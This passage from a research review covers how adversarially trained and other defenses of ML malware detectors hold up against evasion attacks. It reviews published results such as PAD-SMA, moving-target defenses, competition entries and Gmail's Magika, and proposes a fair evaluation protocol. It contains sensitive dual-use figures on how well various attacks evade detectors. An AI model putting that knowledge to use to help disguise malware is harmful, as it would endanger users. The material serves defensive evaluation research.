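The new attack succeeded against PAD-SMA 94.56% of the time, far more often than the attacks in earlier tests. According to Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, PAD-SMA's accuracy stayed above 83.45% against 15 gradient-based attacks with no limit on changes, so none of those attacks succeeded more than 16.55% of the time.

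Part of the new attack's success comes from taking the second model into account. In a separate test, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran an oblivious version that tried to fool only the malware detector. Just 3.32% of the apps it altered got past PAD-SMA. Against DNN+, it succeeded 61.37% of the time, compared with 100% for the adaptive version.

The results also depend on how much effort goes into the attack. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi argue that earlier studies ran their attacks for too few steps and used the same settings against every defense. They allowed 10,000 steps, tuned the settings to each defense, and used their improved rounding method with the older attacks where needed. The next table shows how often some of these attacks succeeded with no limit on changes.

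| Attack | AT-rFGSM | AT-MaxMA | PAD-SMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW (looks for small changes, then rounds them) | 68.36% | 65.37% | 36.82% |
| PGD, ℓ1 version | 79.96% | 32.76% | 69.14% |
| Mimicry (imitates benign apps, without a gradient) | 83.92% | 83.09% | 67.20% |
| PGD, ℓ2 version | 89.21% | 91.75% | 79.90% |
| σ-binary | 99.45% | 96.62% | 94.56% |

Even the older attacks succeeded against PAD-SMA far more often than the earlier figure of 16.55% suggests. The new attack therefore explains only part of the gap, although the two evaluations may have differed in other ways.

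The choice of attack can change which defense looks best. PAD-SMA does much better than AT-MaxMA against CW, but AT-MaxMA leads by an even wider margin against the ℓ1 version of PGD. Under σ-binary, the two are almost equally easy to evade.

### Hindering a search without removing the errors

A defense can stop an attack without making the classifier more accurate on altered files. Suppose a defender rounds a detector's malware score to the nearest 10%. Tiny changes to the input now usually leave the score the same, so the gradient is zero and gives an attack that follows it no direction to go in. But an altered file that used to score 12% now scores 10% and still passes as benign. The defender could try five gradient attacks, see them all fail, and wrongly conclude that the defense works against attacks in general.

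*A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) may contain a real case of this. Li and colleagues ran white-box and grey-box attacks on 800 malicious Android apps. The grey-box attacker knew the training data and features but had to use a substitute for the model. One defense correctly classified 91.50% of the examples from the white-box version of BGA, but only 71.13% of those from the grey-box version.

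Extra knowledge shouldn't make an attacker weaker, because the attacker can always ignore it and use the substitute. The white-box attack must therefore have missed evasive feature vectors that the grey-box attack found. Li and colleagues suspect gradient masking, in which training leaves the model with a gradient that no longer guides the attacker to useful changes.

Researchers who work on image classifiers met this problem earlier. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi cite a 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, for the warning that a defense that survives a weak attacker may not survive an adaptive one. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke image defenses whose designers had tried adaptive attacks. Besides knowing about the defense, a tester has to work out why an attack failed and look for another way to find the classifier's errors.

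### Defenses that are supposed to keep moving

A moving-target defense switches among several models, or replaces them from time to time, so that attackers can't study a fixed target. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such tested four such defenses, including their own StratDef, on two Android datasets (DREBIN and AndroZoo) and a Windows dataset (SLEIPNIR).

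The tests used two main kinds of attack. A transfer attack creates examples that fool substitute models and then tries them on the defense. A query attack repeatedly alters a malicious sample's features and checks the defense's verdict each time. The attacker did not know in either case that the defense was a moving target.

To see whether the defenses really moved, Rashid and Such also submitted the same inputs many times.

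| Defense | Intended movement | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMTD | Replaces its models when the system is idle | Nearly always gave the same answers |
| MTDeep | Chooses among models using game theory | Used only one model in practice |
| Morphence | Replaces its models after a set number of queries | Gave fixed answers until then, and the testers could estimate the number |
| StratDef | Chooses a model for each file | Answers varied by an average of 5.7% on DREBIN and 2.7% on SLEIPNIR |

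The claim that movement would keep attackers uncertain therefore did not hold for DeepMTD and MTDeep, and held only partly for Morphence and StratDef. If an altered sample evaded DeepMTD, MTDeep or Morphence once, it did so again in all 100 repeated attempts. Samples from the black-box transfer attack that had evaded StratDef once evaded it again 95% of the time on DREBIN, 65.4% on AndroZoo and 53% on SLEIPNIR.

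StratDef and Morphence resisted evasion better than the other two defenses, but not against every attack. Black-box transfer attacks evaded Morphence only about 1% of the time on SLEIPNIR and StratDef less than 1% of the time on AndroZoo. Query attacks evaded both defenses on those same datasets, so the low rates mostly reflected how poorly examples made for substitute models transferred.

Rashid and Such credit the better results to more movement and a wider variety of models. But both defenses also include adversarially trained models, and the experiment didn't separate the effects of these three features. The comparison would be more convincing if people with no stake in StratDef repeated it.

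The tests also included a single adversarially trained network, which had been trained on attacks from the same family of algorithms that the transfer attack used. In one AndroZoo experiment, the transfer attack evaded most of the moving-target defenses over 80% of the time, but this network resisted it much better. The network offered little protection against the query attack, which it had not been trained on.

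Veto voting, which flags a sample if any model does, was often hard to evade but again had a much higher false-positive rate than most other defenses.

### A blind challenge in 2019

In the tests above, the testers could study the defense. But MIT Lincoln Laboratory made the adversarial examples for its malware classification challenge at the AICS 2019 workshop without knowing the entrants' defenses. The entrants also didn't know which attacks the laboratory had used or even what kinds of changes it had allowed.

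Each team received 12,536 labelled training samples, none of them adversarial, and 3,133 unlabelled test samples, some of them adversarial. The organisers had replaced the names of all 106,428 features with numbers. The features recorded which Windows system functions each program called when it ran, and in what order. The task was to sort malware into five classes, such as worms and trojans, rather than to tell malware from benign files.

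The organisers scored classifiers by the harmonic mean of their macro F1 on altered and unaltered samples, which stays low if either score is low. Macro F1 balances missed samples against false alarms within each class, then averages the classes equally. Li and colleagues won with 73.60%. Their classifier's macro F1 was 88.30% on unaltered samples and 63.0% on altered ones.

The defenders did not know which perturbations to use for adversarial training, so they used *adversarial regularisation*, which trains on slightly altered feature vectors whether or not a working program could have them. They also reduced each feature to present or absent and combined ten networks.

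Once the organisers had released the labels, Li and colleagues could measure what each part contributed. The table gives macro F1.

| Classifier | Unaltered samples | Altered samples |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 88.91% | 35.00% |
| Present-or-absent features only | 87.99% | 35.47% |
| Adversarial regularisation only | 87.98% | 58.93% |
| Both, with an ensemble of five networks | 88.58% | 62.95% |

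Almost all the improvement came from adversarial regularisation, which raised macro F1 by 24 points on altered samples and lowered it by about 1 point on unaltered ones. This is good evidence that training on adversarial examples the defenders made themselves can help against an attack they know nothing about. Accuracy rose less, from 63.46% with no defense to 76.02% with the full ensemble, because macro F1 gives more weight to the rare classes.

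### Overfitting to the training attack

Li and colleagues then tracked the classifier's loss during training. After about ten passes through the training data, the loss on the organisers' altered samples began to rise sharply. The loss on unaltered test samples changed little until nearly 100 passes. They concluded that the network was memorising the alterations its training attack produced, and that this made it worse at handling others.

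A defender without examples from the unseen attack would find this hard to notice, because performance on unaltered samples would look stable and performance on the training attack could keep improving. But the rising loss doesn't necessarily mean the network misclassified more samples, since loss also rises when a network becomes more confident in its existing mistakes.

The same paper compares the 76.02% accuracy in the challenge with an average of 98.49% for a related defense on DREBIN, where the defenders knew which changes the grey-box attackers could make. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to this knowledge. But the two experiments also differed in their data, features, number of classes (five versus two) and version of the defense.

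Their DREBIN experiment contains a better comparison, with the same data and task. One network was trained on changes from the attackers' actual perturbation set, and another used adversarial regularisation without that set. The table gives robust accuracy against grey-box attacks.

| Attack | No defense | Perturbation set known | Perturbation set unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ version | 0.25% | 100% | 100% |
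| BGA | 0.25% | 100% | 71.13% |
| BCA | 0.25% | 100% | 49.50% |
| Grosse | 1.13% | 97.00% | 11.75% |
| Mimicry, using ten benign apps | 35.25% | 85.63% | 34.88% |

Knowing the perturbation set made a large difference against most of these attacks. Training without that knowledge stopped the ℓ∞ version of PGD completely but had no effect on mimicry. The networks also differed in some training settings, so this knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

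The known set only approximated what works in practice. Li and colleagues ran ten of the original apps in an emulator, and eight worked. After an attack altered the apps, only five did.

### The ELSA benchmark

A more recent public test is the Robust Android Malware Detection Competition, which the EU-funded research project ELSA held at a machine-learning security conference in April 2025. It tested detectors against feature-space attacks, problem-space attacks and changes in apps over time, according to ELLIS's *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*. All entrants were tested on the same data and attacks, a common setup that most of the studies discussed so far lack.

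But entrants in the competition ran the organisers' evaluation code themselves and submitted the results. They could therefore see how their detector did against the attacks before settling on a final version, and could fit a defense to attacks they hadn't chosen.

The winner was the detector from *DeepTrust* (2025), which arranges several classifiers in a sequence and uses conditions to decide which one provides the final classification. Under feature-space attacks, *DeepTrust* claims a score up to 266% better than the next-best entrant's. That is up to 3.66 times the rival's score, but it could still be modest if the rival's was very low.

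Wizwand's *Malware Detection on ELSA-RAMD Track 2*, a third-party table of results dated October 2025, has more detail on what appears to be the problem-space test. It is less reliable than results from the organisers, but the differences it shows are large.

| Detector | Unaltered malware detected | Attacked malware detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 77.3% | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| Sec-SVM | 75.4% | 11.7% | 0.4% |
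| C-PCT | 59.2% | 35.8% | 0.4% |
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 77.7% | 1.0% |

Sec-SVM, the linear detector with capped weights, did little better than DREBIN, the detector it was meant to improve on. DeepTrust lost less than 1 percentage point under attack, but its switching between models could hinder a standard search, as the moving-target defenses did. The result would be much stronger evidence if DeepTrust also withstood an attack designed around its sequence of classifiers.

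Competitions can avoid this weakness by letting people attack the finished entries. Microsoft's 2020 evasion competition did this, with one stage for defenders and another for independent attackers.

### A defense in Gmail

Evidence from deployed systems is scarcer. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studied Magika, a neural network that helps Gmail identify file types and send attachments to the right specialised scanner. The researchers showed that small changes to a malicious file could make Magika misidentify its type. In a controlled test, one such file got through Gmail's checks.

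Google had published the model Gmail was using, so the researchers looked for a private version that would resist attacks developed on public versions. Retraining the model with a different random seed, changing its architecture and having it read different parts of the file all helped at first. Each became much less effective once the attacker trained more substitute models.

Adversarial training helped against changes up to the size used in training, but as changes grew beyond that size, attacks soon succeeded nearly every time. Training on changes of up to 10 bytes reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training on up to 15 bytes reduced it to below 90%. Nasr and colleagues considered this loss of accuracy too large for a service that handles so many files.

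Gmail adopted a defense that uses no attack examples. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to scramble the bytes with a secret key before the network processes them. Full encryption would destroy the patterns the network needs, but a single round leaves enough to identify file types. An attacker without the key can't easily build a substitute network that responds to changes in a file the same way.

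Before the defense, an attacker could fool Magika on 90% of files by changing 13 bytes. Afterwards, a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. The defense's scrambling added less than a microsecond per file.

Part of that improvement comes from keeping the model private. Against a privately retrained model without scrambling, an attacker with one substitute model succeeded on 35% of files by changing 10 bytes, compared with 90% for an attacker who had the model itself. Nasr and colleagues say the defense is meant to stop only transfer attacks. It can still fail if an attacker obtains the model and key, makes very many queries, or changes many more bytes.

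The defense may not work as well for a malware classifier. Nasr and colleagues suspect that it works because file types differ so much that the differences remain after scrambling, but the differences between malicious and benign programs may be subtler. They also tested the defense themselves, so it still needs an outside evaluation like the one they gave Magika.

### Missing evidence from the field

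The Gmail figures measure how often researchers could fool a file-type classifier. They don't show how many real attackers had tried this, or whether less malware reached users after the change. Answering those questions would take records from before and after a defense was deployed, including malware discovered only later and the number of false alarms.

The attacks in these studies may also differ from the methods malware authors use. Nasr and colleagues note that there are very few known cases of criminals using gradient-based attacks to cause harm through a deployed system. They say the usual explanation is that easier methods exist. None of the tests in this section measured whether training a classifier on researchers' attacks helps it catch more of the files that criminals have altered to avoid detection.

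## How to design a fair comparison

To compare how well an adversarially trained detector and a monotonic one handle unseen attacks, a research group has to choose the attacks, how much each attack may change the malware, and how to count the results. Any of these choices can change which detector does better, so the group should make them before it runs the tests.

### Hold out whole groups of attacks

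Leaving one padding attack out of training is an easy test if another padding attack stays in. A harder test is to group attacks by what they change in a file and leave out a whole group at a time. The table shows such groups for some of the Windows attacks that Li and colleagues review in their 2026 study of drift-adaptive detectors.

| What the attack changes | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Bytes in parts of the file that don't run | Kreuk |
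| Instructions, which it replaces with equivalent ones | IPR |
| The location of code | Disp |
| The control-flow graph | SRL, MalGuise |

SRL adds instructions that have no effect to the blocks of the graph, while MalGuise also changes the connections between blocks.

The groups overlap. For example, MalGuise also adds a section to the file, so training a detector on added sections exposes it to part of the attack. Researchers should therefore list every kind of change an attack makes, and call the attack fully unseen only if none of those changes occurred in training.

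With four attack groups, each attack-specific defense needs four versions, each trained without a different group, so that every group is tested once as unseen. Holding out only one group isn't enough, because protection can carry over in just one direction, as it did between Disp and IPR. An attack-agnostic defense needs only one version.

Rotation takes a lot of computing time. Bostani and colleagues needed between 4 and 140 hours to train each of their Android detectors. At that speed, four rotations with five runs each would take 80 to 2,800 hours for a single defense.

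### Keep the held-out attacks away from tuning

An attack held out of training can still influence a defense through tuning, as happened with GreedyBlock-training. Dai and colleagues prevent this in their benchmark for image classifiers with a *knowledge set*, a list of the attacks whose details the defender may use to select a model. The same rule should apply to attack-agnostic defenses, because their designers also choose features, noise levels and window sizes.

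Tuning a defense on the training attack alone can favor a model that does worse against unseen attacks. Kang and colleagues trained image classifiers on an attack that changes every pixel by up to a fixed amount. When they raised this amount from 8 to 16, the score against the training attack rose from 82.6 to 89.1, but the average score against six unseen attacks fell from 42.2 to 37.5.

A sensible compromise is to reserve a separate group of attacks for tuning. The defender trains on some groups, chooses settings with another, and runs the final test on a group used for neither. Every defense should also get the same amount of tuning. Herzog and colleagues left competing detectors at their published settings. This is simple and hard to manipulate, but those settings may suit other data better than the test data.

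Kang and colleagues' scores also allow for the difficulty of each attack. They test a model M against attack A at six strengths, ε₁ to ε₆, and calculate

$$\text{score}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

where Acc is the model's accuracy under attack and ATA is the best accuracy that adversarial training on the same attack achieves. A malware study could do something similar by training a reference detector directly on each held-out group. If the reference detects 60% of the altered files and the defense under test detects 45%, the defense scores 75. Without the reference, a reader might take 45% for a poor result when the attack is simply hard to resist. The reference has seen the attack, so it doesn't compete with the other detectors.

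### An undefended baseline and an adaptive attack

A study should compare each defended model with an undefended model of the same type, trained on the same files and features. If the defense also changes the features, the study should include an undefended model with the new features, because the features alone can account for most of the robustness, as Gimenez and colleagues' 40 hand-picked features did.

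Researchers then have to run every attack from scratch against every finished model. Testing on new files is not enough, as *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) explains. The paper hardens detectors against an attacker that learns a policy for altering malware. It measures robust accuracy on files outside the training set, but the attack policy is the same one that produced the training examples. The paper therefore concludes that only a new policy, trained from scratch against the hardened detector, can find the remaining blind spots.

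A standard set of attacks is a useful minimum. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein combined four attacks on image classifiers into a package called AutoAttack, which needs no manual tuning. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the reduction exceeded 10%.

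A standard set of attacks can misjudge an unusual defense. Dai and colleagues exclude models with random outputs or zero gradients because most of the attacks in their benchmark use gradients. Every defense in the comparison, including these, needs an adaptive attack, meaning one designed against that defense. Otherwise, the defenses with the least-studied designs will look best.

Designing an adaptive attack can take a lot of work. Herzog and colleagues' white-box attack adds pieces of benign code to an app, at each step choosing the piece that lowers the detector's score most. Applied directly to networks of the MalSets type, it would have needed about 10¹² arithmetic operations per step. They used the detector's structure to rank the pieces exactly with about 10⁶ operations. Someone who ran the slow version for a fixed time would have tested far fewer changes and might have wrongly attributed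 the attack's failure to the defense.

### Match budgets and queries

All defenses should be tested under the same limits on how much the attacker may change a file, how many times the attacker may query the detector, and how long the attack may run. Bostani and colleagues give the test attack the same perturbation budget as in training. This makes different training settings comparable, but a study of unseen attacks should also test budgets larger than the one used in training.

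Results can vary widely with how much an attack is allowed to change the input. Kang and colleagues found that a model trained on one image attack seemed to resist another that warps the image when the distortion was small, but lost that protection when the distortion was larger. Their range starts where a model trained on the attack being tested does almost as well as on unaltered images, and ends where that model's accuracy falls below 25% or the images confuse people. For malware, a natural upper end is where files stop working or become implausibly large. According to *DeepTrust*, the feature-space track of the ELSA competition measured detection after 0, 25, 50 and 100 feature changes and picked the winner by the result at 100.

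Attackers under the same nominal limit can still have different options. Herzog and colleagues let every attacker add up to 100 pieces of benign code. Most of the attackers chose only among pieces that add something the detector reads, and left out duplicates. That gave them 7,694 distinct pieces to choose from against MalSets but only 3,143 against detectors with a fixed list of 10,000 features. A study should therefore report both the nominal limit and the options available to the attacker.

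The average number of queries can also mislead. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) reports the mean number of queries the attacker needs to find a successful change. If an attack succeeds on only 2 of 100 files, after 5 queries each, the mean is 5, even though the defense stopped the attack on the other 98 files. A clearer measure is the share of files that evade detection within 10, 100 and 1,000 queries.

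### Fix a low false-positive rate

All the detectors should operate at the same false-positive rate. *Toward Robust Malware Detection* (Huynh, Huynh and Trinh, 2026) proposes a protocol that tests detectors at a rate of 0.1% or lower. Li and colleagues use three rates, which shows whether the ranking of detectors depends on the threshold, but even their lowest rate, 0.5%, is above that limit.

The ELSA competition instead disqualifies any detector that flags more than 1% of a benign test set, before measuring its robustness. One detector can therefore flag the full 1% while another flags only 0.4%, as seems to have happened with DeepTrust and its competitors in the problem-space track. A fair comparison of their results requires first adjusting the stricter detectors to flag 1% as well.

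Each detector needs its own threshold to reach the chosen false-alarm rate. Researchers should set it on benign files that appear in neither the training set nor the final test, then report the rate they get in the test. Measuring a low rate requires many benign files. A detector with a true rate of 0.1% has about a 37% chance of flagging none of 1,000 benign files, so zero false alarms on a set that small is weak evidence of a lower rate. With 100,000 files, the same detector would usually raise 80 to 120 false alarms.

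### Split the data by time

If the data is split at random, a detector may be trained on later versions of a malware family and tested on earlier ones, an advantage it would never have in real use. Herzog and colleagues avoided this by training on Android apps from 2021, validating on the first half of 2022, and testing on the following 30 months. Each month, every detector could learn from 400 newly labelled apps. The test data had about nine benign apps for each malicious one.

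Altered versions of a file should stay on the same side of the split as the original. Otherwise a detector may appear to resist the attack because it recognises the program. Benign files need dates too. Li and colleagues had no dates for theirs and assumed that benign software stayed the same over the test period, so their false-positive rates may not hold for newer programs.

Monthly updates can also expose a detector to the attack being tested, because an altered file that an analyst labels one month can become training data for the next. Herzog and colleagues run one experiment in which altered apps never enter retraining and another in which they replace the originals. A study should report the two results separately, because the first measures resistance to an unseen attack and the second measures how the detector copes as its training data fills up with altered apps.

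### Check that altered files are realisable

An altered file should count as a success for the attacker only if it still works. Pierazzi and colleagues count an attack as successful only when the classifier detected the original app but labels the altered app benign, and the altered app satisfies their problem-space constraints. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* reports a separate *semantics preservation rate*, the share of evasive files that keep the original behaviour. A fair comparison should report this rate alongside the evasion rate. If an attack evades detection on 40% of files but only half of those still work, its useful success rate is 20%.

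Bostani and colleagues recommend attacks that satisfy all the realisability constraints, and they warn that it isn't enough for the altered files to still work. Researchers can check one of these constraints, robustness to preprocessing, by running the defender's usual preprocessing on the altered files and then classifying them again.

Building and running every file may take too long. Herzog and colleagues instead calculated the effect of each added piece of code from feature changes recorded in advance, which makes a large test practical. But the calculation alone can't show that an app with 100 added pieces still runs. Researchers who use this shortcut could build a random sample of the evasive apps and report how many work.

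### What to divide by

Suppose detectors A and B each receive 1,000 malicious files. A detects 900 of them, and an attack then hides 180 of those 900. B detects 600, and the attack hides 60 of those.

| Measure | A | B | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered malware detected | 90% | 60% | A |
| Attack success rate, as a share of detected malware | 20% | 10% | B |
| Newly hidden files, as a share of all malware | 18% | 6% | B |
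| Malware still detected after the attack | 72% | 54% | A |

B has the lower attack success rate, but A still catches 720 files and B only 540. B loses fewer files mainly because it caught fewer before the attack. The attacker doesn't need to alter the 400 files that B already misses, so the attack success rate excludes them.

Dividing by all malware solves this only if the numerator also includes the files that the detector missed from the start. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* divides the number of successful adversarial samples by the number of files submitted. In the example, this would give 28% and 46% if files that evade detection without modification count as successes, and 18% and 6% if they don't. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi generated adversarial examples from all 3,104 malicious samples in their test set, so their success rates may not be comparable with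 those of studies that attack only detected malware.

The last row of the table is the most useful for a defender choosing a detector, provided that A and B have the same false-positive rate. The attack success rate measures only how much damage the attack itself does.

### The common-malware-set rule

Even for that narrower question, the attack tests A and B on different sets of files, 900 for one and 600 for the other. Li and colleagues avoid this by attacking only the *common malware set*, the files that every model in the comparison detects at the chosen false-positive rate.

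Suppose A detects all 600 files that B detects, plus 300 more. If 60 of A's 180 losses are among the 600 shared files, both detectors have an attack success rate of 10% on those files. A's other 120 losses come from the 300 files that B never detected. Comparing the detectors only on the shared files keeps A from looking worse just because it also detected malware that is harder to detect.

As Li and colleagues acknowledge, though, the common set is biased towards easy samples, because the weakest model largely determines which files remain. A file that all the models confidently flag is probably harder to hide than one that barely crosses the threshold, so attack success rates are likely to be lower than for malware in general. The rule also does not count the 180 additional files that A still catches after the attack.

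Adding one poor detector to a study can shrink the common set and change every other detector's result. The threshold also affects the size of the common set. In Li and colleagues' September test, the set had 54 files at a false-positive rate of 0.5% and 317 at 2%. If an attack succeeds more often at one rate than at the other, part of the difference may come from the change in files.

Results on the common set are still worth reporting next to the share of all malware that each detector catches after the attack. A study could also compare each pair of detectors on the files that both detect, so that a weak third detector doesn't affect the comparison.

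### Relative robustness

Bostani and colleagues deal with a different kind of unequal start. A model that already resists most attacks has little room to improve, so they divide the gain in robust accuracy by the largest gain that was possible:

$$R_{\text{rel}}=100\times\frac{R_{\text{hardened}}-R_{\text{undefended}}}{100-R_{\text{undefended}}}$$

Both robust accuracies are percentages measured with the same attack and budget. If training raises robust accuracy from 80% to 90%, the gain is 10 of a possible 20 points, so the relative robustness is 50%. A rise from 20% to 60% is a gain of 40 of a possible 80 points, which is also 50%. In both cases, training halves the share of adversarial examples that evade the model.

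Although the scores are equal, one finished model still misses 10% of the adversarial examples and the other misses 40%, so a defender would normally prefer the first. Relative robustness measures what the training contributed, and Bostani and colleagues propose it for comparing training across different features, classifiers and settings. It doesn't measure how safe the resulting detector is or whether it has become worse at detecting unaltered malware.

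The measure becomes unstable when the undefended model is already very robust. A rise from 99% to 99.5% also scores 50%, though in a test of 200 files the difference is one file. Losses can look extreme too, since a fall from 90% to 80% scores −100%, while a fall from 20% to 10% scores −12.5%.

Other relative measures need the same care. *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023) gives an example in which adding a second attack after the first raises the evasion rate from 0.01 to 0.10. This is an increase of 9 percentage points, or 900%. A reader needs the original rates to interpret either number.

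### Perfect knowledge and repeated runs

Bostani and colleagues recommend testing defenses against attackers with several levels of knowledge. They warn against treating an attacker with perfect knowledge as the worst case, as studies often do. In most cases, their PGD-trained neural networks were less robust to EvadeDroid than to the perfect-knowledge attack PK-Greedy. EvadeDroid is a black-box attack that can make different changes from PK-Greedy.

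An attacker with perfect knowledge could also use EvadeDroid's changes. Perfect knowledge is the worst case if the permitted changes stay the same and the search is good enough. So to measure the effect of knowledge, a study should allow every attacker the same changes and vary only what they know. Herzog and colleagues come close with five attackers, ranging from one that adds benign code at random to one that knows the whole model.

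Bostani and colleagues' advice to fix the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, is more debatable. They argue that repeating every run is impractical in a large study and that averages can still reflect chance.

A fixed seed lets other researchers reproduce a result, but it doesn't show whether the result depends on that seed. Defense A might beat defense B with seed 1 and lose with seed 2. Researchers running a large study could use one seed for a broad search, then use several seeds to retrain the few models they want to compare. Herzog and colleagues average their results over five seeds.

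### Combining the results of several attacks

A study that tests many attacks usually has to summarize the results, and the choice of summary can change how the defenses rank. In this invented example, three defenses each detect the same 100 malicious files before any attack. The cells show how many they still detect afterwards.

| Defense | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Mean over attacks | Worst single attack | Detected after every attack |
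|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95 | 95 | 50 | **80** | 50 | 40 |
| Y | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | **70** | 10 |
| Z | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | **60** |

Defense X has the best mean because it does very well against two of the three attacks, and Y has the best result against its worst attack. Z does best against an attacker who tries all three attacks on each file. Out of 100 files, this attacker can hide 90 from Y, because each attack hides a different 30, and 60 from X, because the attacks hide 5, 5 and 50 different files. The attacker can hide only 40 from Z, because all three attacks hide the same 40.

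Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommends the last column, which he calls *attack bundling*. He shows that the result for the worst single attack can be almost completely misleading. If each of 100 attacks fools the model on a different one of 100 files, each attack has a 1% success rate, but together they fool the model on every file. Even the bundled result may be too favourable to the defense, since an attack outside the bundle could fool the model on more files.

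Bundling assumes that the attacker can try several attacks on a file before using it, which is realistic for someone with a copy of the model. An attacker who can only query the detector has to divide the permitted queries among the attacks, and a fair test should count the queries used by all of them. If the defense is randomized, Goodfellow suggests choosing the altered version of the file that does best on average over repeated queries, because a version that evades the detector once may not do so again.

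Average and worst-case rankings also differ in real comparisons. Dai and colleagues score image defenses relative to models trained directly on each attack. The highest average score was 67.76 out of 100, while the highest worst-case score was 3.30. The three defenses with the highest worst-case scores ranked fourth to sixth by average score. For one training method, longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score.

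The mean also depends on which attacks the researchers include. With three padding attacks and one control-flow attack, the padding attacks get three-quarters of the weight. Averaging within each group and then across groups gives each kind of change the same weight. For the bundled result, researchers have to run all the attacks against the same model. If they rotate the held-out group, they should calculate this result separately for each rotation, because each rotation produces a different model and no attacker faces all of them at once.

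### Uncertainty

A success rate measured on a small test set can look more precise than it is. If an attack hides 5 of 54 files, its success rate is 9.3%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 20%. With 50 of 541 files, the rate is almost the same, but the interval is about 7% to 12%. The smallest and largest common sets in Li and colleagues' study contain 54 and 541 files.

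When two defenses are tested on the same files, researchers should count the files on which the defenses disagree, because the totals alone don't show how easily chance could explain the gap. Suppose that one defense detects 150 of 200 altered files and the other detects 140. If they disagree on only 10 files, all detected by the first, chance would produce such a one-sided result about once in 500 times. If they disagree on 90 files, with 50 detected only by the first and 40 only by the second, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

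These calculations treat files as independent, but variants of one malware family often succeed or fail together. 500 files from ten families therefore provide much less information than 500 unrelated files. Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole families when they calculate the interval. They should also show how much results vary between months and between training runs, because a larger test set reduces neither kind of variation.

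### Clean detection and cost

The study should report detection of unaltered malware on the full test set, at the same threshold as the attack tests. The balance of malicious and benign files matters for any measure that includes false alarms. If a detector catches 70% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate, its precision (the share of alerts that are correct) is about 99% when half the files are malicious, but about 89% when there are nine benign files for each malicious one. Huynh and colleagues recommend reporting precision and detection rate together across thresholds when the classes differ in size.

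A comparison of training times should include the time spent generating adversarial examples. In Li and colleagues' study, the undefended detector took 0.24 hours for each monthly update, and the versions trained on PGD took 0.71 to 1.08 hours. The slowest version, which trained on MalGuise examples made from both older and newer malware, took 18.40 hours, of which 17.66 were spent attacking the older files. A detector that needs monthly updates may require this time at every update rather than only once.

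The time a defense takes per file also matters, especially for smoothing methods that classify many versions of each file. Huynh and colleagues suggest that practitioners set limits in advance, such as 10 milliseconds per file and one false alarm per 1,000 benign files, and state how often they plan to update the detector. A defense that exceeds the limits may still be useful for a second check on suspicious files, but it doesn't belong in a comparison of detectors that scan every file.

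### A results table to fill in

A study should fill in this table once for each held-out group at each false-positive rate. Every percentage needs a confidence interval and the number of files it is based on. Unless a row specifies another set, detection rates are calculated over all the malware in the test, including files the detector missed before the attack.

| Result | Undefended | Attack-specific defense | Attack-agnostic defense |
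|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks used in training | | | |
| Attacks used in tuning | | | |
| False-positive rate in the test | | | |
| Unaltered malware detected | | | |
| Malware detected after known attacks | | | |
| Malware detected after held-out attacks, mean | | | |
| Malware detected after the worst held-out attack | | | |
| Malware detected after every held-out attack | | | |
| Malware detected after the adaptive attack | | | |
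| Attack success rate on the common malware set | | | |
| Relative robustness | | | |
| Score relative to a detector trained on the held-out group | | | |
| Share of evasive files that still work | | | |
| Files hidden within 10, 100 and 1,000 queries | | | |
| Variation between training runs and between months | | | |
| Training time, including attacks | | | |
| Time to classify one file | | | |
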